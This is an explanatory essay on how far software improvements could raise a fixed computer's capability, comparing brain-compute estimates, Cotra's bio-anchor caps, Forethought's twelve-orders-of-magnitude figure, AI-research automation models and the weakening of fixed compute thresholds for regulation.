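Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These are his personal judgements, and neuroscientists disagree on the question. He warns that the experts who were willing to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

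The table's estimates span nearly ten orders of magnitude, but they don't necessarily conflict, because each is an estimate of an amount that would be enough. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, so is 10²⁰. None of the four methods finds the minimum. Carlsmith compares asking for the minimum to asking how many FLOP/s "superintelligent aliens" would use to match a person, and leaves that question to others.

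The lowest sound estimate of the speed needed to match the brain is the most useful for judging the ceiling, because it shows that the largest number of machines could match the brain with the right algorithms. If 10¹³ FLOP/s are enough, a V100 has ten times the necessary speed. If at least 10¹⁷ are needed, a V100 has only a thousandth of the necessary speed, but Fugaku has four times as much as it needs.

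### Is the brain close to the best possible?

A brain is energy-efficient if it uses few joules per operation, and algorithmically efficient if it uses few operations per task. It could use almost the least possible energy for each signal and still send a million times more signals than the task requires.

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, about 150 times less than a V100. This difference matters a lot to the owner of a data centre, but it doesn't affect a fixed computer's ceiling. The machine's speed is given, however much electricity it uses, so the ceiling depends on how many operations the best program needs.

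Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, argues that its energy use is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for a system of its size and cooling. Because evolution came close to the best possible design in several respects that engineers can measure, he thinks it probably found good algorithms too. Deep learning, a different kind of search, has arrived at methods similar to the brain's, which suggests to Cannell that both are approaching the same limit.

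His critics reply that two similar methods can both be wasteful. Deep learning also took some of its ideas from the brain, so the resemblance is not independent evidence. And evolution could only find algorithms that suit slow components. If the brain has a tenth of a second to recognise an image, and each neuron needs about a millisecond to respond, it can take at most about a hundred steps in a row. A V100 has time for 10⁸ clock ticks in the same period. If the best way to recognise an image were a sequence of a thousand quick steps, evolution could not have used it.

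Cannell answers that fast sequential processing scales badly because moving data to and from distant memory takes time and energy. That is a good reason to build parallel machines, but a fixed computer has already been built. If it has a fast processor, its best program can use that speed.

The brain is plainly inefficient at some tasks. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes an enormous number of spikes, but a chip can do it in one operation. Chess is a harder case. Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed is over a million times the speed of the PC that could have played at Kasparov's level, by hippke's first estimate. Kasparov can't have used his whole brain for chess, but the program evidently needed far less computation than a whole brain can perform.

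Cannell limits his claim to the kinds of thinking brains evolved for, and regards arithmetic and similar tasks as ordinary computer science. Carlsmith similarly says that recognising predators and food is a fairer test of a brain than board games. The restriction is reasonable, but it can make the claim impossible to refute. If people exclude each task as soon as somebody finds a much better algorithm for it, the brain will always look efficient at the remaining tasks.

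Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a far smaller machine could do what a brain does. Carlsmith lists several facts that favour this view. The brain had to fit into a skull and run on little energy, using slow and unreliable parts, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. The instructions for building it had to fit into a genome that holds no more than about a gigabyte, too little to specify each of 10¹⁴ synapses. An engineer with a fast, reliable chip might get the same results with much less computation.

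Some people also point to mathematicians such as John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had brains of ordinary size but achieved far more than most people. If a brain's wiring counts as its program, a typical brain performs well below its ceiling. But the comparison covers only a few subjects, and it doesn't show how much smaller a brain could be.

Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. It is partly compatible with Yudkowsky's view, though the two sound like opposites. A machine that has to match the brain on every task must be large enough for the most demanding one. If a single task needs nearly all of the brain's resources, a much smaller machine cannot match the brain on every task, even if it could do science, write software and play chess better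 than any person. Anyone who cares mainly about those three activities would still want to know how small that machine could be.

Neither side has decisive evidence. To confirm Christiano's claim, somebody would have to prove a lower bound on the computation needed for one of the brain's harder tasks, and such proofs are rare even for precisely defined problems. Somebody could confirm the opposite view for a given task by writing the program, as chess programmers did.

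### A chip beside a brain

The V100 was already three years old when Carlsmith used it as an example. The H100, which competitors in the NanoGPT speedruns were still using in 2026, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain.

| | V100 | H100 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ probably enough |
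| Memory (bytes) | 3×10¹⁰ | 8×10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 700 | 20 |

If each synapse stores about one byte, it would take between 1,250 and 12,500 H100s to match the brain's memory. One byte may be too generous, since synapses could be as redundant as neurons seem to be. But Carlsmith's estimates assume adequate memory, so even if he is right about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a single H100 might still not match a person.

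Existing programs put a lower bound on a single chip's ceiling without relying on evidence about the brain. EXAONE 4.0, the small model that scored 74 per cent on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, fits on one H100 without compression. The chip's ceiling on those questions is therefore at least 74 per cent.

Models of this size have little room for facts, and their parameters normally don't change while they run. A person who starts a new job gets better at it over several months, and Carlsmith includes the computation for this kind of learning in his estimates. A model on a single chip usually has to keep what it learns in its working text or in separate notes, unless somebody trains it further. No program has yet made one chip do everything a person can, but this could be because the chip is too small or because nobody has found the right program.

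## How do forecasts set a limit on software progress?

Nobody can say how well the best program for a given chip would perform, so forecasters who need a number estimate how much further algorithms can improve. They usually measure the improvement in effective compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines this as the amount of physical computation a developer would need for a given level of performance if algorithms had not improved. As a formula,

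effective compute = C × S

where C is the physical computation in FLOP and S is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 at some reference date. If a developer can now train a model with 10²² FLOP that would have taken 10²⁵ with the methods of 2020, then S has risen from 1 to 1,000.

The ceiling then becomes a limit on S. If S can rise only another thousandfold, a computer running the best possible software would do as well as one a thousand times larger running today's software.

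A single factor is convenient because performance on a mixture of tasks has no natural unit, but it leaves a lot out. Small models have improved quickly at reasoning and hardly at all at storing facts, so the room left for improvement probably differs between the two. Some gains appear only in large training runs. If the methods of the reference year could never reach a certain level of performance, no amount of computation with them is equivalent to a program that does.

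### Cotra's caps

Ajeya Cotra gave explicit limits of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then projected how fast algorithms would improve, computation would get cheaper and budgets would grow.

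She used six "anchors" for the amount of computation. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Three anchors assume a neural network that performs about as many operations per second as a brain. Their horizons range from seconds to years, a horizon being roughly how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The genome anchor assumes a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

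Each anchor had its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own cap:

| Anchor | FLOP needed in 2020 (median) | Time to halve it | Cap on the total gain | Years to the cap at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100 | 23 |
| Network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100 | 20 |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 3 years | 1,000 | 30 |
| Network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000 | 20 |
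| Network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000 | 27 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000 | 33 |

The last column assumes a steady pace. In Cotra's model progress slows as it nears the cap, so reaching it would take longer.

The caps rise with the size of the task because Cotra assumed that a technically harder problem leaves more room for better methods. If training took 10⁴¹ FLOP with 2020 methods, those methods would be little better than repeating evolution, and researchers could expect to find many shortcuts.

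Cotra based her rates mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also cited commercial solvers for mixed integer programs, such as deciding how many lorries to send on each route at the lowest cost. On unchanged hardware, the time these solvers took halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. She chose slower rates for a transformative model because image classification and integer programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks that large groups of researchers can work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could reduce the computation it would need only indirectly, and they might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

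The solvers' progress is hard to reconcile with the caps. Twenty-one years of halving every 13 months gives a factor of about 700,000, which is seven times Cotra's highest cap of 100,000 and 7,000 times her lowest of 100. A transformative model may be harder to improve than a solver, but the solvers' progress shows that software in general has no limit near either cap. Cotra made no strong claim for these caps. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, quotes her statement that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

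### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. The first is about Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

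Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things. The first is the available computing power, which forecasters can read off a graph. The second is how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power it takes to build such an AI at each level of knowledge, and about this, he writes, "we know almost nothing". An error in any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast.

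The objection is especially strong against a cap on software. A neuroscientist who estimated the brain's computation in 1980 should have got the same answer as one in 2020, although programmers in 1980 would have needed far more computation to do the same work. Cotra accounted for the methods of 2020 by multiplying the brain's estimated operations per second by ten, and she let the training requirement fall over time. But her caps limit how far better knowledge can reduce that requirement, and we can't determine that limit by measuring a brain.

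Yudkowsky argues that a machine could match a person with less computation than a brain uses, because general intelligence is very recent and evolution has had little time to refine it. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, may be close to 100 per cent efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. He concludes that the brain's software is less than 1 per cent as efficient as it could be.

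The argument from age is plausible, but the 1 per cent is his judgement rather than a calculation. He also cites the brain's energy use, which is about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum, but that doesn't show how many operations a task needs. If he is right, software could improve on the brain by more than a factor of 100. Because this is a minimum for the possible improvement, it can show that a cap is too low but not where the cap should be.

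Defenders of the report could answer that it was never meant to pinpoint a date. Epoch AI describes training one big model as an unusually brute-force approach. A method that needs less compute might arrive sooner, so the report's date can serve as a "soft upper bound". On this reading, a cap on software progress that is too low makes the bound later than it needs to be, but not wrong.

Later events support part of each position. Astral Codex Ten finds that the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026, and that progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come sooner than her median estimate of about 2050, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something else. Astral Codex Ten calls this mostly right, since expected dates had moved to between the late 2020s and the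 2040s.

### How fast is software improving?

Most of Cotra's error came from the rate of algorithmic progress. In 2025 John Crox compared actual trends with the assumptions of Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model two years earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten, both forecasters were close on budgets and on the price of computation. But they had expected algorithms to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. Physical computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress, grew 10.7-fold a year. The two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the measured rate. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

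Other estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The table converts halving times and totals into yearly factors:

| What improved | Period | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for a transformative model | from 2020 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Language models in small training runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 1.3 |
| Image classifiers (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Solvers for mixed integer programs | 1996–2017 | 1.9 |
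| Language models (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 2.5 |
| Frontier language models (Epoch AI's figure) | 2020–2025 | 3.0 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tasks. Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's low figure to her reliance on AlexNet, an easy task. The estimates also depend on the scale of training. For someone who trains only small models, the 20-fold gain over eleven years works out to 1.3-fold a year, the rate Cotra assumed.

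METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) projects a total software efficiency gain of 10³ to 10⁸ by 2035. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls its estimates of algorithmic progress "still highly uncertain". If the gain begins in 2026, it averages about 2.2-fold a year at the low end and nearly 8-fold at the high end.

If software efficiency had grown by a factor of 3.0 a year from 2020, it would have passed Cotra's caps of 100-fold in 2024 and reached her caps of 1,000-fold in 2026. This doesn't strictly refute her, because the caps apply to the compute needed to train a transformative model, and nobody has measured how much that has fallen. But a forecaster who expects progress over the next decade to resemble the last decade's can't keep these caps.

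### The estimate of twelve orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) leaves far more room. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI might transform society, published it as a rough note and warned that it had less confidence than usual in the method and the conclusions. It estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, "possibly more". The calculation has five steps:

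1. A person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. This is what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years.
2. GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train if the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 was as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.
3. If each of GPT-6's computations was as useful as one of a brain's, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Software could therefore improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.
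4. Better data and better algorithms could improve on human learning by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

An earlier version of the note put the midpoint at 13.

The fourth step contributes more than half of the total and depends most on judgement. Forethought takes the range from work by Davidson and Houlden (2025). On data, they argue that the brain gets too little training for its size, that people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and that the material they study could be much better. On algorithms, they make the familiar points about biological constraints, blind evolution and differences between individuals, and add that people can share what they know only through language.

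The second step now looks too high. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, so a model released almost four years earlier probably took much less than 10²⁹ FLOP to train. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any training run was about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

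The following variations, which Forethought did not publish, repeat its sum with other inputs. They keep Forethought's range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for the fourth step and use the low and high ends of Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate for the brain.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Human learning (FLOP) | Model's training (FLOP) | Gap | Total orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁹ | 5 | 9 to 15 |
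| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 5×10²⁶ | 2.7 | 7 to 13 |
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 10²⁹ | 7 | 11 to 17 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 3 | 7 to 13 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5×10²⁶ | 0.7 | 5 to 11 |

The calculation leaves less room for improvement if a human-level model needs less computation with present methods. Every version still allows more improvement than Cotra did for the lifetime anchor, and in all but the last, even the low end is above her highest cap.

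The result seems very large when applied to a single model. Twelve orders of magnitude below 10²⁹ is 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a V100 at full speed performs in 17 minutes. At 15 orders of magnitude, the same chip could train the equivalent of GPT-6 in one second. A model that ran at the brain's supposed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use 10¹⁷ FLOP in 100 seconds, which is too little time to read a textbook chapter at human speed. So the model would also have to run on far less computation than a brain.

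The factor could instead describe what better methods would do with a large budget. In that case, 10²⁹ FLOP used perfectly would achieve what present methods would need 10⁴¹ FLOP to achieve, and the factor would not imply that a mind could be trained in 17 minutes. This is easier to believe, since the largest known gains grow with scale. But it concerns systems far more capable than people, and a comparison with human learning provides little evidence about those.

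Programmers often make careless code ten times faster by tuning it, but a 10¹²-fold gain nearly always requires a different kind of method. A new method has produced a gain that large before, on the textbook problem of finding the stretch of numbers with the largest sum, but the first method for that problem obviously repeated the same additions many times. No one has shown that training a neural network involves waste on that scale.

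### What kind of limit is it?

Forethought also estimates limits for hardware, using physics. Present chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. If each 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, Landauer's principle allows at most 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, so the energy efficiency of ordinary chips can improve by at most about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Only reversible computing could go further. Forethought adds 5 orders of magnitude for building more chips with energy captured on Earth, or 14 with all the energy of the sun.

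The figure for software is based on a working example, the human brain, plus improvements that seem achievable, so it doesn't rule out further progress. Forethought gets its combined total of 18 by adding this guess of 12 for software to a physical upper limit of 6 for chips.

On a fixed computer, only software can improve. Even then, the 12 orders of magnitude don't measure how far the machine is from its limit, because they concern training. If somebody finds a way to train ResNet-152 with a millionth of the computation, a V100 running it will classify pictures no faster and no more accurately than before. The discovery helps the V100's owner only if developers use the saved computation to find a better program, and how much better a program of that size could be is a separate question.

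### When would a cap matter?

If software improves by a factor of g each year, it reaches a cap of H after

log H ÷ log g years

| Remaining gain | At 1.3 a year | At 3 a year | At 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 26 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 44 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 10¹² | 105 years | 25 years | 15 years |
| 10¹³ | 114 years | 27 years | 17 years |

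At threefold progress a year, each order of magnitude takes about two years, so it makes little difference whether Forethought's midpoint is 12 or 13 orders of magnitude. The rate matters more, because sixfold progress would reach 10¹² ten years sooner than threefold.

A forecast for 2035 covers about nine years. If software improved threefold a year, it would gain a factor of about 20,000, and at sixfold a year, about 10 million. A cap above METR's high estimate of 10⁸ would therefore have no effect before 2035, so a forecaster for that year can ignore whether the cap is 10⁹ or 10¹⁵. But if the remaining gain were only a factor of 100, software would reach the cap in about four years at the slower rate, and any later progress would have to come from hardware.

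### Forecasts in which AI does the research

A steady rate may be the wrong assumption if AI systems take over improving AI. For his model, Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the training requirement but divided AI research into many tasks. He then estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to automate all the tasks than to automate a fifth of them. Software helps close that gap while AI speeds up the research. If software reached its limit partway, more or better hardware would have to cover the rest.

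AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at nearly all mental work. An important quantity in the model is "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Each doubling of effective compute raises this skill by m doublings, but each doubling of software efficiency is harder to find than the last, by an amount that depends on a parameter β. If hardware and everything else stay the same, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before.

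If m is larger than β, progress keeps accelerating until it approaches physical limits. Under the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the chance of this is 38 per cent. If m is smaller, improvements in taste alone can't keep progress from slowing.

The table shows how much this matters. It starts from threefold progress a year, which doubles efficiency every 7.6 months, and includes cases where m is 0.2 above β and 0.2 below it. The 0.2 is an invented figure.

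| Total gain | m larger: each doubling takes 13% less time | Steady | m smaller: each doubling takes 15% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 years | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 3.7 years | 6.3 years | 13 years |
| 100,000 | 4.4 years | 10 years | 38 years |
| 10¹² | 4.9 years | 25 years | 1,060 years |

When progress accelerates, the cap has almost no effect on the date. Software goes from 100,000 to 10¹² in about six months, and without a cap the formula would reach infinity shortly afterwards. But the cap does determine how capable the resulting systems are, which is why Forethought wanted to estimate it. If progress slows instead, a cap of 10¹² doesn't matter because nobody will get near it.

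AI Futures Project now expects full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it expects AI to speed up research less before that point. In METR's simplified version of the model, strongly diminishing returns are among the assumptions that delay automation most. METR names two main uncertainties, how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into automating real tasks, neither of which is a limit on software.

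### Could progress stop long before the limit?

Forethought says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress well before it reaches any physical limit. In the past, algorithms improved threefold a year while the computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and researchers probably also had more computation for experiments. If computation stopped growing, the same researchers would test fewer ideas and progress would probably slow.

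Automating the researchers would help less than it seems if experiments are the bottleneck. Suppose half the time in a project is spent waiting for training runs to finish. An AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. The problem is worse for inventions whose benefits appear only at large scale, because tests on small models can miss them.

One reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments, which is what the AI Futures Project means by taste. The NanoGPT competition gives this some support, since a later model saved far more training steps than the two earlier agents had saved in all their runs. A second reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same computers can train ten times as many models to a given level. This helps as long as researchers can learn from models at that level,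 but much less if they always have to test ideas on models as large as the latest ones.

METR's projection suggests that software can still improve a great deal under fairly ordinary conditions. METR projects a gain of 10³ to 10⁸ by 2035 if computation keeps growing at its current rate, even without full automation. The low end alone equals or exceeds four of Cotra's six caps. Anyone who expects progress to stop earlier has to explain why the recent trend will break within a few years. Diminishing returns alone may not be enough, since researchers already faced them during that trend.

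If progress slows, it will be hard to tell whether software is near its limit. In the last column of the table, a gain of 100,000 takes 38 years whether the limit is a million or 10¹², and a forecaster would see the same curve in both cases.

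## Which definition of the ceiling can a forecast use?

Forecasters can't tell from the curve of past progress how far away the best possible program is, but they can choose which programs to count. Leaving out programs that nobody is likely to find lowers the ceiling and makes it more useful for predicting what will happen.

### Four meanings of "equivalent to the brain"

Carlsmith faced a similar choice in defining the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a human brain. His appendix sorts the possible meanings into four groups, which differ mainly in the programs they allow. He asks how much computation a task needs rather than how well a machine can do, but the same restrictions on programs can be used for both questions.

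The broadest concept is the smallest number of FLOP/s on which any program, whatever its design, could perform the tasks a brain can. Carlsmith objects, as he does with his bridge, that existing examples don't reveal this minimum, which would in any case be a poor guide to when such a program will arrive.

A forecast could narrow the question by counting only programs that work somewhat like a brain. This excludes many unknown shortcuts and makes neuroscience more relevant, but it requires deciding how brain-like a program must be. Simulating every molecule is presumably too strict a requirement. It seems too lenient to accept any program that divides its work between two hemispheres, as the brain does, and then does everything inside each one as efficiently as possible. Any line between these two standards looks arbitrary.

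The problem arises even for a chip that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith imagines the video game Donkey Kong running on a MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, and asks how many FLOP/s it would take to run the game the way the chip does. A programmer could simulate every transistor, simulate only the logic gates, or keep the general design and replace the part that adds numbers. Each approach would take a different number of FLOP/s. Carlsmith also tests his concepts on the V100, a GPU for which they should give 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Simulating its transistors would take far more than that, and copying only its general design might take less.

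Nick Beckstead, who guided Carlsmith's project, suggested that every state of the program should correspond to a state of the brain, and every change of state to a change in the brain. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work, but someone would still have to specify how exact the match must be and which operations count as basic. He gives probabilities for a looser version, in which the model has one unit for each neuron and one connection for each synapse, each with roughly the role it has in the brain. His median estimate for running such a model is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he gives about a 15 per cent chance that less than 10¹³ FLOP/s would be enough.

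Findability constraints admit only programs that a stated process could produce, such as a particular training method or a project with a given amount of data and money. Carlsmith prefers the version based on how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems to match the brain will use, because it is the most directly relevant to forecasting dates. To estimate that number, a forecaster has to predict which kinds of search find which kinds of program. Versions based on a search like evolution, or on an engineer as good as evolution, are hard even to define.

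The last group of measures treats the brain as if it were an engineered computer. One measure counts the brain's operations per second, but it's unclear whether to count spikes through synapses or the far more frequent opening and closing of ion channels (pores in cell membranes). Another counts the additions and multiplications the brain literally performs, but many of its processes may not correspond to basic arithmetic. The measure based on an arbitrarily skilled programmer also belongs to this group.

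AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses the brain as a standard for software. Software is "human-level" if, for any behaviour a human can produce, it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Hardware is human-level if it performs as many computations per second as a brain at no greater cost. AI Impacts compared a worker paid $100 an hour with hardware that lasts three years, and calculated that the date when hardware reaches this standard falls between 2003 and 2058.

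Human-level software is a milestone rather than a ceiling, since a program could use hardware more efficiently than a brain does. Its position also depends on how much computation the brain performs, which is uncertain. Suppose a program matches a person at everything while running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the program is 100 times as efficient as the brain, and if the brain performs 10¹³, the program is a hundredth as efficient. This difference is irrelevant to a forecaster who wants to know what a given machine will do. AI Impacts points out that better software can make up for worse hardware, and vice versa.

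### A ceiling with a search budget

Findability is the most useful of these ideas to a forecaster, and it can be turned into a definition of the ceiling. The formula below is new. It adds Carlsmith's findability constraint to Russell and Subramanian's score V(l, M, E), the result that program l achieves on machine M in task environment E.

Let S be the search budget, everything that developers may spend on finding or training a program. A search plan is a way of spending it, such as training a thousand small models and then enlarging the best one. Then

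ceiling of M in E with budget S = the maximum, over all search plans that cost at most S, of the expected value of V(l, M, E)

where l is the program that the plan delivers.

The formula uses an expected value because nobody knows in advance which program a plan will produce. A forecaster lists the possible results, gives each a probability based on present knowledge, and takes the weighted average. For example, a developer might be sure of scoring 78 by tuning an existing model. A riskier plan at the same price has a 60 per cent chance of 85 and a 40 per cent chance of 75, which averages 81. If these are the only plans the developer can afford, the ceiling for that budget is 81.

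Without the averaging, somebody could get around the budget by typing in the best possible program, which would use almost none of S. But nobody knows which program that is, and a string of symbols picked without that knowledge has a very low expected score. Working out which symbols to type takes labour or computation, which uses up part of S.

If S is unlimited, developers can test every program that fits in the machine's memory and keep the best, so the formula gives the ideal ceiling as originally defined. At the other extreme, if people spend nothing beyond what they have already spent, the formula gives roughly the best existing program. The match is only rough because a little tuning would often improve that program, as it probably would have for modern logic solvers on a computer from 1999.

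Between these extremes, a larger budget never lowers the value, because developers can still carry out any plan that fit the smaller budget. The value also never exceeds the ideal ceiling.

Under this definition, two forecasters with different probabilities will get different ceilings, and a new discovery can change the ceiling even though the machine is the same. Anyone who uses it in a forecast therefore has to state the date, the size of S and the reasons for their probabilities. The ideal ceiling has none of these complications, but nobody can calculate it for a realistic machine and task.

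### Four answers for one graphics card

Suppose Nvidia's RTX 5090, the gaming card in Epoch AI's comparison, has to answer new science questions like those in GPQA-Diamond. A forecaster could describe the card's limit on this task in four ways.

| Definition | What a forecaster has to know | What anyone can measure | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal ceiling | How well the best of all possible programs would do | A lower limit, from working programs | Whether to leave such cards unmonitored for good |
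| Ceiling with a search budget | The budget and what it is likely to find | What past budgets found | Investments and rules meant to last several years |
| Best program today | Which programs exist and fit on the card | The score itself | What to buy or deploy now |
| Extrapolated trend | How long the trend will last | Past scores and their dates | Plans for the next year or so |

The scores in Epoch's data support only a rough range for the card's ideal ceiling. It is probably at least about 74 per cent, the score of EXAONE 4.0 before the compression needed to fit it on the card, and it can't be above 100 per cent. This range doesn't help a buyer, but it gives a cautious regulator reason not to assume that the card's performance will stay at its present level.

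The best program today is the only one of the four definitions that a laboratory can measure directly, but it goes out of date quickly. In September 2024 the best small model in Epoch's list scored 47 per cent. A regulator who had treated that score as the limit would have been wrong by 27 points within ten months.

Extrapolation would have predicted those ten months better, but it doesn't explain where the gains came from, and a forecaster has to choose a scale. In July 2025, a straight line through the two scores would have given a forecast of more than 100 per cent for May 2026, which is impossible. Assuming instead that the odds of a right answer would keep growing at the same rate would have given a forecast of 90 per cent.

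A forecaster who defines the ceiling by a search budget has to list the causes of the trend. The budget has to include the larger computers and models that developers used to train the card's best programs. If those became unavailable, the trend might break even though the card and its ideal ceiling had not changed.

The expected score suits an investor better than a regulator. A regulator who fears that a card could help to design a weapon wants to know the chance that a search will find a program above some dangerous level, even if the average result is harmless. The probabilities used to calculate the expected score also give this chance. In the example of the two plans, the riskier one has a lower worst score but a 60 per cent chance of reaching 85, which would matter to a regulator who considered 80 dangerous.

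### When AI systems do the searching

AI systems that do research enlarge the search budget by adding labour, and many copies can work at once. They can also make better use of the rest of the budget by choosing more informative experiments or writing faster training code.

Some of the evidence from 2026 comes from companies reporting their own results. Anthropic measured the 52-fold speed-up that its own model achieved on training code, and Prime Intellect reported its own experiment with NanoGPT agents. The evidence for OpenAI's bound on matrix multiplication is better because other groups have also proved the bound.

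In each case a machine or a mathematician could check the result by timing the code, measuring the loss or following the proof. An AI researcher can try thousands of ideas when a test takes minutes. A proper test of whether medical advice is good may require patients and take years, so extra labour will add much less to the useful budget. Cheap labour also doesn't remove the need for computation, as the NanoGPT experiment showed.

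A larger S can raise the ceiling with a search budget but never lower it, so AI research moves that ceiling towards the ideal ceiling. How far it moves depends on how program quality is distributed among the programs the search might reach. The table below uses two invented cases in which developers test programs at random and keep the best. The ideal ceiling is 1 in both cases.

| Programs tested | Expected best score if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Expected best score if one program in a million scores 1 and the rest 0.5 |
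|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.505 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 0.816 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Suppose AI researchers raise the number of tests from 1,000 to 10,000. The expected score rises by less than 0.005 in both cases, so the researchers might conclude that they are close to the limit. They would be right if scores were evenly spread, but in the other case almost the whole distance to the limit would remain, and a further thousandfold increase in tests would cover nearly all of it.

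Real searches are less blind than this because each result guides the next attempt. That makes them faster, but it doesn't reveal what the searchers have missed. The first NanoGPT agents, for example, missed a considerably better program that a later model found.

### Why a fixed compute threshold loses force

Governments could use the amount of computation in a training run as a sign of how dangerous the resulting model might be. For example, they might require developers to report every run above a certain number of FLOP. Such a rule relies on the relation between computation and capability, which changes as algorithms improve.

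Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the relation as

p = f_a(b)

where b is the computation used in training, p is the model's performance and f_a is the algorithmic efficiency of the time. When f_a improves, two things happen. The *access effect* lets people reach the same performance with less computation, and the *performance effect* lets everyone get more from the same amount. Cheaper hardware strengthens both. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

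If efficiency triples every year, then three years from now a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To keep supervising the same capabilities, regulators would have to cut the compute threshold to a third of its value each year. More and more developers would then need supervision, many of them with harmless projects.

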